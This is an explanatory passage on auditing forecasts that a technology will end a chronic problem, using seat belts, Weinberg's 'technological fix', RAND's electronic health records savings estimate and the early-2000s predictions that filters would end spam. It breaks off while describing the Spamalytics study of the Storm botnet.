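# Auditing forecasts that a technology will end a chronic problem: spam filters, formal verification, memory-safe languages and defensive AI

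## What these forecasts claim and what an audit checks

A transformation forecast is a prediction that a technology will end, or nearly end, a chronic problem, usually within a stated time. Bill Gates made one in January 2004, when he said spam would be solved within two years. Computer scientists have made others about mathematical proof and safer programming languages, and people now make them about artificial intelligence. Some of these forecasts come true, but others fail even though the technology works as its designers promised. An audit identifies what has to happen, besides the invention, before the problem goes away.

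A transformation forecast combines three claims: that the technology will work, that enough people will use it, and that its use will end the problem. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other two. A successful trial, for example, supports only the claim that the technology works. Kentaro Toyama, a former head of Microsoft Research India, worked on 50 or more projects there that aimed to make a social difference, and very often they failed at scale. "The technology worked, but had no impact," he told an audience at MIT, according to MIT Tata Center's *Kentaro Toyama* (2015).

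### An everyday example: the seat belt

Seat belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats of a car by 45%, according to Kidd's *Seat belts*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (a US research body funded by insurers). Yet in 1983 observers found only 14% of front-seat occupants in the United States wearing one. Ignorance does not seem to have been the main reason. According to Marist Poll, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in 1985 that a study commissioned by carmakers had found that 86% of Americans believed belts saved lives but only 41% used them.

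Simple arithmetic connects the three claims. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45%, and a share *u* of people wear one, then belts prevent 0.45 × *u* of the deaths that would occur with no belts at all. At the 1983 level of use, that is about 6%. *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), from the US government's road safety agency, NHTSA, reports 91.3% use, which raises the share to about 41%. This calculation assumes that wearers and non-wearers drive equally safely. Kidd notes that people who don't wear belts tend to be riskier drivers, so the true benefit is probably somewhat smaller. Even if everybody wore a belt, more than half of the deaths would remain.

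Much of the rise in seat belt use followed government action. New York brought in the first state law requiring belts in December 1984, and every state except New Hampshire now requires adults in the front seats to wear them. Fines and visible policing matter too. Kidd cites research in which raising the fine from $25 to $100 was associated with a gain of six to seven percentage points in use. When North Carolina ran the first statewide "Click It or Ticket" campaign in 1993, use among drivers rose from 64% to 80% after three weeks of enforcement.

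The belt needed all of this to save lives on a large scale. A precondition is something that must hold for a technology to produce the predicted result. An institutional precondition concerns people and organisations rather than whether the technology works. It covers who adopts the technology, pays for it, sets the standards, is liable, maintains it and enforces its use. A hidden precondition is one that the forecast never states, or that its author states but people repeating the forecast leave out. NHTSA's sentence about the 45% figure includes the words "when used". Those words are easy to omit when repeating the number, but for many years most of the difficulty was in getting people to wear belts.

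Whether the problem has ended depends on the outcome measure, which is the quantity used to judge the forecast. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, including pedestrians and motorcyclists whom seat belts could not have helped. The death rate per mile travelled was the second lowest on record. Someone who had predicted "far safer driving" could cite that rate as success, but no measure would support a prediction that road deaths would end.

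### Weinberg's technological fix

The hope that engineering can solve problems without changing how people behave is much older than software. Its best-known advocate was Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. He called the method the "technological fix". *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) dates the phrase to 1965.

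Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that technological remedies are simpler than social ones because they depend on far fewer people's decisions. A social problem exists, in his account, because many individuals behave in a socially unacceptable way. The usual remedy is to persuade or force them to behave differently, often against their own short-term interest, and this is slow and uncertain. By comparison, he wrote, mobilizing the Manhattan Project was relatively simple once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy.

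Contraception was his clearest example. The pill works only if a woman stays motivated to take it every day, whereas she has to accept an intrauterine device only once. Borrowing from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, he likewise argued that building a safer car is quicker, and probably surer, than teaching everyone to drive carefully.

Weinberg claimed less for technology than the phrase "technological fix" suggests. He called such fixes "incomplete and metastable" (stable only until something disturbs them) and said they tended to replace one social problem with another. He conceded to his critics that putting a fix into effect "requires a positive social action" and that technology "will never replace social engineering". He thought technology could make hard problems less hard and give people more time to solve them.

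In the same article, Weinberg makes a transformation forecast of his own. He had "little doubt" that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear desalination plants would be built on many dry coasts, supplying water without any need to change people's attitudes to using it. The Soviet Union had run small plants of this kind since 1964, Johnston notes. Weinberg's confidence came from the engineering, but the large plants also needed a government to pay for them. He himself later argued that such projects were too expensive and too long-range for the free market, and the Johnson administration did not take up the scheme he had developed with Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission.

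### The objection: somebody has to carry the fix

Critics replied that a technological fix still needs supporting institutions. Richard Meier, a chemist turned urban planner, shared much of Weinberg's optimism about technology. Weinberg wanted to build farming and industrial complexes around nuclear reactors. According to Johnston, Meier answered that earlier large complexes had been "dismal failures" because their planners had neglected "people problems" such as laws, customs, education, marketing and management. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer conceded that safer cars and the polio vaccine made obvious sense, since both fitted values that people already held, but they did not believe that poverty would be solved in the same way.

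Weinberg replied to Burns and Studer that social remedies also have unforeseen side effects and have gone wrong more often than technological ones. He may have been right, but this does not answer Meier's point. Meier was saying that the reactors would not deliver their expected benefits without social measures, rather than proposing such measures in their place.

Weinberg later moved a long way in this direction. In *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), he argued that nuclear power would need institutions that lasted for centuries, and compared them to the body of professionals who have maintained the Dutch dikes for about a thousand years. He concluded that neither technology nor social engineering alone would be enough for nuclear energy.

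The same report lists seat belts among its examples of technological fixes, which it defines as needing "little or no alteration of social behavior". He gave the talk behind it in 1977, and six years later only one front-seat occupant in seven was wearing a belt. The belt resembles the pill under the test he applied to contraception in 1966, because people have to decide to use it every time they get into a car. Engineers had a device that would have removed most of that decision, an interlock that limits what the car can do until the people in front buckle up. Congress banned interlocks in the 1970s but has since relaxed the ban. In a more recent trial that Kidd describes, drivers easily got around them by sitting on the belt or buckling it behind their backs.

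Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, turned the objection into a general theory: technology multiplies what people and institutions already intend and are able to do, rather than adding a fixed amount of progress wherever it goes. It therefore achieves almost nothing where capacity is close to zero. Toyama asks the reader to imagine an academic and a very poor farmer from a remote village, each with the same internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The academic would raise far more, and the difference cannot come from the computer. Toyama also cites the education researcher Mark Warschauer, who found that computers can improve teaching in well-run schools but have no effect, or a harmful one, in schools that struggle with the basics.

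This is a persuasive account of what happens when a technology arrives, but it is too strong as a claim about permanent limits. Institutions can develop around a technology later, although for seat belts this took decades. In 1983, no US state had a law requiring adults to wear them, but states later passed such laws.

Fixes also differ in how much support they need. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) retells a story that Howard Scott, a leader of the interwar technocracy movement, liked to tell. Passengers kept falling from the crowded running boards of early streetcars despite laws, policing and public education, so engineers built cars without the platforms. Somebody still had to buy the new streetcars, but a few purchasing decisions replaced the daily caution of thousands of passengers. Vaccines have a similar advantage over the teaching of reading, a contrast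 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson draw in their rules for technological fixes (ASU News, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*). Weinberg was right to count decisions, and an auditor needs to count those that remain after the fix and ask who makes them and how often.

### Finding, fixing and installing

In software security, those decisions fall to several groups of people, and the field's basic terms reflect this. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, such as to steal data or take over a machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so called because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. A patch is a change to software that fixes a flaw, and it protects users only once they install it.

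A vulnerability goes through three stages before it stops being a danger. First, a researcher, an automated tool or an attacker has to find it. Then the software's maker, which may be a company or a few volunteers, has to write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. Finally, every organisation that runs the software has to install the patch, which can mean taking an important system offline. Progress at one stage does not automatically lead to progress at the next.

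Organisations are getting worse at installing patches. The US telecoms company Verizon analyses security breaches every year, and in its 2026 report the exploitation of vulnerabilities accounted for 31% of incidents, against 13% for stolen passwords, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Verizon also looked at how some 13,000 organisations had handled the flaws in a public US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full patch had risen from 32 days to 43. The data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, so that surge cannot explain the decline.

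*Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, notes that the typical organisation in Verizon's data faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before. It also says that reports of flaws arrive faster than people can deal with them, and blames the backlog for the closure of reporting programs such as that of cURL, a widely used free tool for transferring data. In these conditions, a technology that only finds flaws faster could add to the backlog.

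Security also involves an opponent, which road safety mostly does not. Adaptation is a change of method by an opponent, or by nature, in response to a technology. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, attackers move on to whatever remains unpatched, and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. A technology can therefore work when it is released and work less well a year later, even if it hasn't changed.

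### The steps of an audit

An audit goes through five steps, in this order:

1. State the forecast so that it can fail, with an outcome measure, a level that would count as "ended" and a date.
2. List what the forecast depends on, including the hidden preconditions and the adaptation that an opponent is likely to attempt.
3. Compare it with a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases whose results serve as a starting estimate for the new one.
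4. Put a probability on the forecast, beginning with that estimate and adjusting it for the preconditions that look stronger or weaker this time.
5. Apply the result to the live claim, checking which preconditions already hold and naming the evidence that would change the number.

Spam filters, formal verification and memory-safe languages are three especially useful past cases for auditing forecasts about software. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification (a precise statement of what the program must do). A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch.

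An audit of this kind can show which conditions the forecast depends on most. For seat belts, it would have shifted attention from the strength of the webbing to whether people would buckle up and whether anyone would require them to. An audit can also narrow disagreements. Two experts may agree that a tool finds flaws but disagree about whether hospitals will install the patches, and they can at least look for evidence on that.

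An audit cannot show that a forecast is false just because earlier ones were. Past failures lower the initial estimate of its chances, but a precondition that was missing then may hold now. A long list of preconditions doesn't show that a forecast is false either, since anyone could write an equally long one for the polio vaccine or the electricity grid, and both succeeded. In 1983, 14% of Americans wore seat belts, and an auditor who concluded from this that Americans would never wear them would have been badly wrong.

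## How to state the forecast and list what it depends on

Most transformation forecasts are first worded too vaguely to be proven wrong, so an audit begins by rewriting them. Bill Gates's prediction that spam would be solved within two years has a deadline, but "solved" could mean that spammers give up, that filters keep nearly all spam out of inboxes, or that people stop minding what gets through. If filters improve while spammers send more, the problem shrinks for people reading email but grows for the companies running the mail servers. Once the results are in, defenders and critics of the forecast can each choose the meaning that suits them.

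A forecast that can fail fits into a sentence of this form:

By *date*, *mechanism* will bring *outcome measure* to *threshold* for *population*.

The outcome measure needs a point of comparison as well as a unit. "Lower costs" may mean lower than last year or lower than they would have been without the technology, and these differ a great deal when costs are rising anyway. The threshold is the number at which the forecaster would agree that the problem has ended or nearly ended. The population is the group whose problem the forecast is about. The forecast needs a date because without one the forecaster can always ask for more time. It also needs a mechanism, so that the technology doesn't get credit when the problem shrinks for unrelated reasons.

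Suppose a forecaster in 1983 had predicted that by 1995 seat belts would prevent 40% of the deaths that front-seat occupants of American cars would suffer without them. A belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45%, so about 89% of those occupants (0.40 ÷ 0.45) would have to wear one for the forecast to come true. Filling in the template shows that the forecast depends on raising belt use from 14% in 1983 to 89% in twelve years.

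### Four ways to find preconditions

Forecasters rarely list everything their claims depend on. Planners, intelligence analysts, a psychologist and two scholars of science policy have each devised a method that helps to make such a list.

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army in the late 1980s. Dewar later set it out in a book, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). The method starts from an existing plan and looks for what could undo it:

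1. List the plan's assumptions, including those its authors never wrote down.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change substantially if they failed) and vulnerable (a plausible event could make them fail within the plan's lifetime).
3. Name signposts, which are events that would warn that an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
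5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

An auditor mostly needs the listing, the sorting and the signposts. If a forecast of cheaper hospital care assumes that hospitals' computers can read each other's files, a good signpost is the share of hospitals whose computers can. The method works best on a detailed plan, which a forecast made in a speech lacks. People also struggle to list assumptions that everyone around them shares.

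US intelligence analysts use a shorter exercise called the key assumptions check, described in the government handbook *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). Analysts write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it, then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. For each premise, they ask why it must be true, how confident they are in it and what would undermine it. They then keep only the premises the conclusion requires. The handbook illustrates this with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when many people assumed that the killer was a lone white man driving a white van. The attackers were a Black man and a Black teenager in a dark blue Chevrolet.

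This exercise is good at exposing weak premises in an existing argument, but less good at finding facts that nobody thought relevant. For example, someone examining an argument about software might not think to consider how insurers pay hospitals.

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. A team leader briefs everyone on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all, and the leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying reasons for it. The exercise also makes it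 easier for doubters to speak, since the leader has asked everyone for reasons the plan failed.

For an audit, the announcement might be "It is 2019, every hospital has electronic records, and care costs as much as ever." A nurse might answer that the new screens take longer than the old paper, and a hospital accountant that the software makes it easier to bill. The premortem's main weakness is that people explain the failure from their own experience, so a room full of software engineers would probably give neither answer. It also produces many explanations without indicating which are likely.

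Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson took a different approach in *Nature* in 2008. They asked which problems suit a technological fix at all, and proposed three rules:

- The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
- People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
- Research is most likely to make a decisive contribution when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

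Vaccination passes all three. A dose of vaccine contains nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works reliably even in what they call a "notoriously dysfunctional health care system". According to ASU News, they argue that the obvious benefit lets doctors, parents, school districts, insurers and manufacturers coordinate, and has helped vaccination advance despite opposition since its earliest use. The technical core is more than two centuries old and came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom rather than from basic research.

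Teaching children to read fails all three. No method has stayed dominant, and Sarewitz and Nelson see no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective over a century. Hill, citing their article in *Three rules for technological fixes*, notes that what works depends heavily on the setting. Useful knowledge has to reach children through training, incentives and how schools are organised, all of which are hard to change.

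The rules are quick to apply, but they can mislead. Hill recounts that Sarewitz and Nelson used them to recommend research on removing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Since then, solar power has become cheap and spread around the world, while air capture remains tiny. In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz conclude that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technological progress. Their counterexample is the electric battery, which Alessandro Volta developed without a body of theory or a standardised core to improve. They recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising options.

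Almudi and colleagues have experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each of the three rules, then combine the scores *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ into one number. The result must rise with each score, give the rules equal weight, and be 0 if any score is 0. Multiplying the scores is one simple way to meet these requirements. But the zero condition fits poorly with their own example, since experts who scored Volta's battery at 0 for its missing core would have ruled it out. An auditor would do better to treat a low score as a reason to look more closely. The rules also don't cover whether anyone will try to defeat the technology.

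### A checklist for every audit

These methods depend on their users to think of the right institutions. A fixed checklist takes little effort and helps guard against omissions. The eight items below come up in each of the later audits.

1. Who adopts? Count the decisions that using the technology still requires, as in Weinberg's argument for technological fixes.
2. Who pays, and who benefits? If the buyer keeps most of the gain, adoption tends to look after itself.
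3. Shared standards. Some technologies work alone, and others are worth little until everybody's version can connect.
4. Existing stock. Old machines, old code and old records stay in use for years after something better arrives. Somebody has to replace them, convert them or live with them.
5. Maintenance. Find out who will keep the technology working after the launch, and with what money.
6. Liability or enforcement. Ask what happens to a person or company that ignores the technology or uses it badly.
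7. A usable definition of success. People who disagree about the technology should still be able to agree on whether it is working.
8. Adaptation. Look for anyone who would lose money, power or access if the technology worked, and ask what they would do about it.

When considering who pays and who benefits, it helps to separate internal savings, which go to the organisation that buys the technology, from external savings, which go to somebody else. *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology*, a 2008 report from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), makes this distinction. For example, a computer system that warns a doctor about a duplicate blood test saves money for the patient's insurer. The doctor who bought the system gains nothing if a separate laboratory does the tests, and loses income if the doctor's own office does them. CBO expected technologies with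 mainly internal savings to spread without government help and those with mainly external savings to spread very slowly.

Shared standards often depend on the same incentives. Barry Chaiken, a physician who advises on health technology, writes in PSQH's *Health IT & Quality* (2013) that American banks once refused to connect their systems because they feared losing customers. They competed to install the most cash machines, at over $10,000 each, until they saw that nobody could win. They then agreed to accept each other's cards for a small fee, which made the machines profitable. Engineers could presumably have linked the machines earlier, but the banks had no reason to want that.

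For each item, an auditor records whether the forecaster stated it, whether people repeating the forecast kept it, and whether it holds now. A missing item lowers the forecast's probability by an amount calculated separately later.

### RAND's forecast for electronic health records

In 2005 most American doctors still kept their patients' records on paper. That September, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that computerised records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. Five of the seven authors were RAND researchers, and the other two were consultants to RAND's health division. The sponsors included Cerner and General Electric, which sold electronic record systems.

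The figure includes projected efficiency savings of $77.4 billion a year once 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices had adopted the systems, which took fifteen years in the model, from 2004 to 2018. The rest, about $4.5 billion, came from avoiding harmful drug errors, with $1 billion in hospitals and $3.5 billion elsewhere. To get these numbers, the team collected published results from places that already used such systems, scaled them up to the whole country, and simulated more providers adopting them each year.

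In the template, the forecast is roughly that by about 2019, electronic records will save the US health system $81 billion a year before subtracting costs, compared with 2004 levels of adoption, mainly through shorter hospital stays, less paperwork for nurses and more economical use of drugs. Subtracting costs makes a large difference. Hillestad (2008), in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, told a Senate committee that net savings over the fifteen years would average about $34 billion a year.

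#### What the authors stated

The 2005 paper defined "potential" savings as those that would follow if "interconnected and interoperable EMR systems are adopted widely and used effectively" (EMR stands for electronic medical record, and interoperable systems can read each other's data). It added that the savings also required "appropriate changes in health care", and that its estimates described what could happen, not what would. The savings therefore depended on four stated conditions: connected systems, wide adoption, effective use and broader change in how health care works.

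They also saw a problem with incentives. Hospitals and doctors would have to buy the systems and would typically lose revenue as a result, while an estimated $23 billion of the yearly savings would go to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and $31 billion to private payers. In *Health Information Technology*, a summary for policymakers, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005) warned that piecemeal adoption could make a connected system harder to build later, because incompatible systems would be so expensive to replace or convert.

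One assumption was harder to see because it lay in the choice of evidence. When a published study found that computerised records had no effect or did harm, the authors took this as a likely sign of poor implementation. In an endnote, for example, they mentioned a study in which a computerised ordering system had increased medication errors, and said they assumed a carefully redesigned process would avoid this. CBO objected that ignoring unfavourable results clearly biased the estimate. The authors had disclosed the choice, but a reader who saw only the $81 billion figure could not have known about it.

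The estimate for the largest item, shorter hospital stays, was also weak. It accounted for $34.7 billion of the $77.4 billion in efficiency savings. CBO found that it averaged the results of three studies. Two covered one hospital each and reported reductions of 5% and 30%, while the third used data from 1996, when hospitals were already cutting costs under pressure from insurers. CBO also doubted that costs would fall in proportion to the length of stay. If a computer helps a hospital do a patient's scan a day sooner, the hospital still has to do the scan.

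A similar objection applied to savings on paper records. About half of American doctors worked in practices with fewer than four practitioners, where the person who fetched the charts usually also booked appointments and sent out bills. Such a practice would still have needed that person for the other tasks, so it could not have cut the job when there were no more charts to fetch.

#### What people dropped

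Most of the conditions disappeared as soon as other people used the figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Backs Use of Digital Health Data* opened with the $81 billion and no conditions, although it soon mentioned warnings that the technology would be hard to implement. Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005) kept the fifteen-year period but called the savings "net". When RAND (2006) announced another study, its summary of the 2005 result kept "wide adoption" as a condition but dropped connection, effective use and changes in health care. The US health department, HHS, used almost the same sentence.

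The numbers also became garbled. The 2005 article put the cumulative net saving at $371 billion for hospitals and $142 billion for doctors' offices, a total of $513 billion. The line under its title gives the savings as "$142–$371 billion", which looks like a range of uncertainty. Chaiken's article in PSQH treated the two figures as a range for the fifteen-year total and said that this averaged $81 billion a year, but fifteen years at that rate would come to more than $1.2 trillion.

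Barack Obama's presidential campaign shortened the RAND study's timetable. Henig and Robertson (2008), in *Obama's Inflated Health 'Savings'*, examined his promise to lower premiums by up to $2,500 for a typical family by the end of his first term, partly through electronic records. The campaign's estimate included $77 billion a year from the RAND study, a level the study did not project before about 2019. The campaign also changed who would receive the savings. David Cutler, a campaign adviser, told Henig and Robertson that the $2,500 came from dividing the total savings by the number of people and multiplying by four, so it included money that would go to governments and employers. A memo by the campaign's advisers did mention the need for incentives to use the technology wisely.

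Hillestad did not encourage any of this. He told Henig and Robertson that the $77 billion was not a net figure and that he was "not real confident" of 90% adoption by 2019. A month later he told the senators that wide adoption and connection were "necessary but not sufficient" for real change. By then CBO's director had complained, in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008), about how people were using the study in the policy debate. The director also pointed out that RAND measured savings against 2004 levels of adoption, although some providers would have bought the systems without any new law. A politician could not credit those providers' savings to a new programme.

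The forecast was still very influential. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which set aside around $30 billion to increase adoption. AJMC's *In 2nd Look, Few Savings From Digital Health Records* (2013) quotes *The New York Times* as reporting that RAND's optimistic predictions had helped encourage the federal payments.

#### What failed

In *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*, RAND researchers Kellermann and Jones (2013) checked the forecast's four stated conditions one at a time. About 40% of physicians and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic electronic record. The leading systems could not exchange data with each other, and health systems had had little incentive to demand that they do so. The records worked more like frequent-flyer cards, which tie a customer to one airline, than cash cards, which can be used anywhere. Many clinicians found the software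 slow and awkward, and Kellermann and Jones suggest this may be because clinicians were not the vendors' main customers.

The wider changes in health care had not happened either. Most insurers still paid a fee for each service, so a hospital that did less work earned less. The 2005 article predicted that savings would reach insurers as hospitals and doctors delivered care more efficiently. But electronic records also make it easier to document and bill for more services, an adaptation the article did not allow for. Conversable Economist's *Why Has Health Information Technology Been Ineffective?* (2013) quotes a *New York Times* analysis that found hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare in 2010 than five years earlier, at least partly because they had changed the billing codes they assigned to emergency patients. This did not require anyone to break the law, and the *Times* did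 not establish how much of the increase reflected care that hospitals had previously failed to charge for.

The checklist gives this result:

| Precondition | In RAND's 2005 work | When others repeated the figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices over 15 years | Often kept, as "wide adoption" | Slow until the subsidies, then fast in hospitals |
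| Who pays and who benefits | Providers pay, insurers gain most | Mostly dropped | Subsidies helped buyers, but fee-for-service still dominated in 2013 |
| Shared standards | Systems must connect | Dropped | Unmet in 2013 |
| Existing stock | Incompatible systems would be costly to convert | Dropped | Systems that could not exchange data led the market in 2013 |
| Maintenance | Counted as a cost | Lost when people called the savings "net" | No sign that it caused the shortfall |
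| Liability or enforcement | Proposed legal protection for hospitals using the systems | Dropped | The 2009 law tied payments to "meaningful use" |
| Definition of success | Savings against 2004 adoption | Baseline dropped, sometimes the date as well | CBO rejected the baseline for judging new laws |
| Adaptation | No allowance for heavier billing | Absent | Hospitals and doctors billed for more |

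Kellermann and Jones also noted that national health spending had risen from about $2 trillion in 2005 to $2.8 trillion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because spending might have risen even faster without computers. The timing in RAND's model provides a fairer check. The model projected savings of $21 billion a year by the fifth year and $59 billion by the tenth, 2013, so the forecast's defenders could not say that it was too early to expect any savings.

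Kellermann and Jones defended the forecast by attributing the shortfall to the design, implementation and use of the technology, not to flaws in their colleagues' analysis. They wrote that the predicted benefits should follow once certain conditions hold. Those conditions were certainly unmet. But one of them, that the technology be "used effectively", is defined only by its results, so the same defence could be made after any disappointing outcome. The 2005 paper had used similar reasoning when it attributed unfavourable studies to poor implementation. An auditor should ask for a measure of each condition that does not depend on the savings, such as the share of hospitals that can open a rival's records or the share of their income that comes from fee-for-service payments.

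#### Later evidence on savings

Hospitals adopted electronic records quickly once the government paid for them to do so. Adoption was the condition that Hillestad had publicly doubted. *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers* (Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen, 2021) reports that fewer than 10% of hospitals used electronic records before the 2009 law, and that 97% of reporting hospitals had certified systems by 2014. Those percentages measure slightly different things, since a hospital can have a certified system and use little of it. RAND's starting figure for hospitals, 20–25%, had also included some that had signed a contract but installed nothing. Even so, this was a very large change in a few years.

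The savings have been much smaller than the change in adoption would suggest. Bronsoler and colleagues reviewed the medical and economic research and found that health information technology improves care and lowers costs, but that the effects so far are modest, slow to appear and highly variable. *Economic Value of Data and Analytics for Health Care Providers* sorted 30 studies of electronic records by the economic effect on the providers who use them. Twelve found a positive effect, eight a negative one, four none and six a mixture. Review of Optometry's *EHRs Cut Health Care Costs a Bit* describes one of the more encouraging results. Outpatient care cost about 3% less, or $5.14 per patient per month, in three communities that had adopted electronic records than in six that used paper.

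None of this adds up to $81 billion a year. The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* found no study showing a favourable industry-wide effect. Most people heard a version of the forecast in which wide adoption brings the savings. That version has had a reasonable test in hospitals and has done badly. RAND's original version is harder to judge because it depended on conditions that the country as a whole had not met.

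Some organisations came closer to meeting these conditions. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health organisation, combines insurance with its own hospitals and doctors, so it keeps most of what it saves and its staff work within one system. If RAND's reasoning was right, electronic records should have produced savings there first. CBO's report describes a 2005 study of two Kaiser regions that had introduced them. The study found no change in the number of duplicate laboratory tests or in the use of scans. CBO suggested that Kaiser may already have cut unnecessary tests by other means, leaving little for electronic records to save. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which also runs its own hospitals and clinics, however, says that its records system has lowered costs and greatly improved care.

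## Spam filters: the forecasts of 2002 to 2004 and what happened

In the early 2000s many people expected engineers to end spam. Two forecasts from those years are easier to audit than most because they explained how this would happen. In December 2002 the programmer and essayist Paul Graham argued that better filters could make spam unprofitable, so spammers would stop sending it. In January 2004 Bill Gates promised an end to spam within two years, through methods that would identify senders or make them pay. Researchers have since infiltrated a spam network and traced where its customers' money went, so there is unusually good evidence of where the reasoning went wrong.

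### How Graham's filter worked

Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, described a filter that learns from the user's own mail. Earlier filters relied on rules that somebody had written to catch particular features of spam. In Graham's design, the user throws spam into a separate trash can, and the program compares it with the rest of the user's mail. For each token (a word or other fragment of text), it calculates the probability that a message containing the token is spam. Graham's example is "cash", which occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones:

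(200/1000) ÷ (3/500 + 200/1000) = 0.2 ÷ 0.206 = 0.971

When a new message arrives, the program picks out the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 in either direction and combines them:

*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ ÷ [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅)]

Graham treated a message as spam if the result was above 0.9. Suppose a message had only two tokens. If both had the same probability as "cash", the result would be 0.999. If one was "cash" and the other was a friend's name with a probability of 0.2, the result would be 0.893 and the message would just get through. With fifteen tokens, most results are close to 0 or 1, so the exact cutoff makes little difference.

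A filter of this kind is hard to fool. Spammers can avoid suspicious words, but they can't easily add innocent ones, because the most innocent words are the names of a user's friends and the vocabulary of the user's job, which differ from person to person. Misspellings such as "Freee" soon become evidence of spam themselves. Graham received about 45 spam messages a day and only about one a week reached his inbox, so his filter caught roughly 99.7%.

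### Graham's argument about money

The forecast was about spammers' income. In direct marketing, revenue is proportional to the response rate, and people can't respond to a message they never see. A filter that catches 95% of spam therefore cuts revenue by a factor of 20, and one that catches 99.5% cuts it by a factor of 200. Graham took his prices from a spammer who had told the *Detroit Free Press* that he charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses. If filters cut responses a hundredfold, the same mailing would be worth $220, and Graham doubted that this would cover the spammer's costs.

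Graham himself acknowledged that everyone would go on receiving spam if the people who responded to it, who could be as few as 15 in a million, went on seeing it. He suspected that these people were the least likely to train a filter, so he urged AOL and Microsoft to supply filters already trained on other users' mail. His forecast therefore depended on the default settings of the least careful users' software, and the accuracy of a programmer's own filter was weak evidence about those settings.

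Graham also expected spammers to adapt. He predicted that future spam would consist of a bland sentence followed by a link, and that filters would come to rely on the link and on the headers, the technical lines that record a message's route. He concluded cautiously that if statistical filters did not end spam, they would at least reduce the amount people saw.

### Gates's two-year promise

Gates made his forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2004. Duncan's *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* quotes him as saying, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." According to Mara's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* (2004), he described several remedies, including identifying the sender of each message and making the sender solve a puzzle that only a live person could manage. He thought the most promising remedy was electronic postage, which would let the recipient decide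 whether to charge the sender a fee.

Microsoft spokesman Sean Sundwall promised less, saying that in a couple of years spam would be down to "a very manageable level" and would be "almost an afterthought". At the time, the filtering company Brightmail estimated that spam made up about 60% of email, up from 58% a month earlier. In November 2004 Gates extended his deadline, saying he hoped to have the problem under control within two years. Virus Bulletin's *Most-spammed sees end in sight* (2004) pointed out that he had given the same time frame ten months before.

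Each forecast omits a detail needed to audit it. Graham predicted an effect on the amount of spam that spammers send but gave no date. Gates said spam would be solved by January 2006 without defining "solved".

Graham's and Gates's proposals also differed in how much they depended on other people's cooperation. Graham's filter was useful to the first person who installed it, even if nobody else did. Postage is of little use until many senders and mail companies agree on a way to collect it, and until then a recipient who insists on it will mostly lose mail from people who haven't joined. Sender identification has a milder form of the same problem. Gates had in effect predicted that large numbers of organisations would cooperate within two years, although neither he, in the remarks Mara reports, nor the spokesman mentioned this.

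### What one botnet's spam earned

For several years nobody outside the business knew how often spam led to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured this in *Spamalytics* (2008) by taking over part of a working spam operation, the Storm botnet. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and can control remotely. Storm's ordinary machines sent the spam and received their instructions through other infected machines that acted as go-betweens. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which joined the network as go-betweens, and edited the instructions that passed through them.

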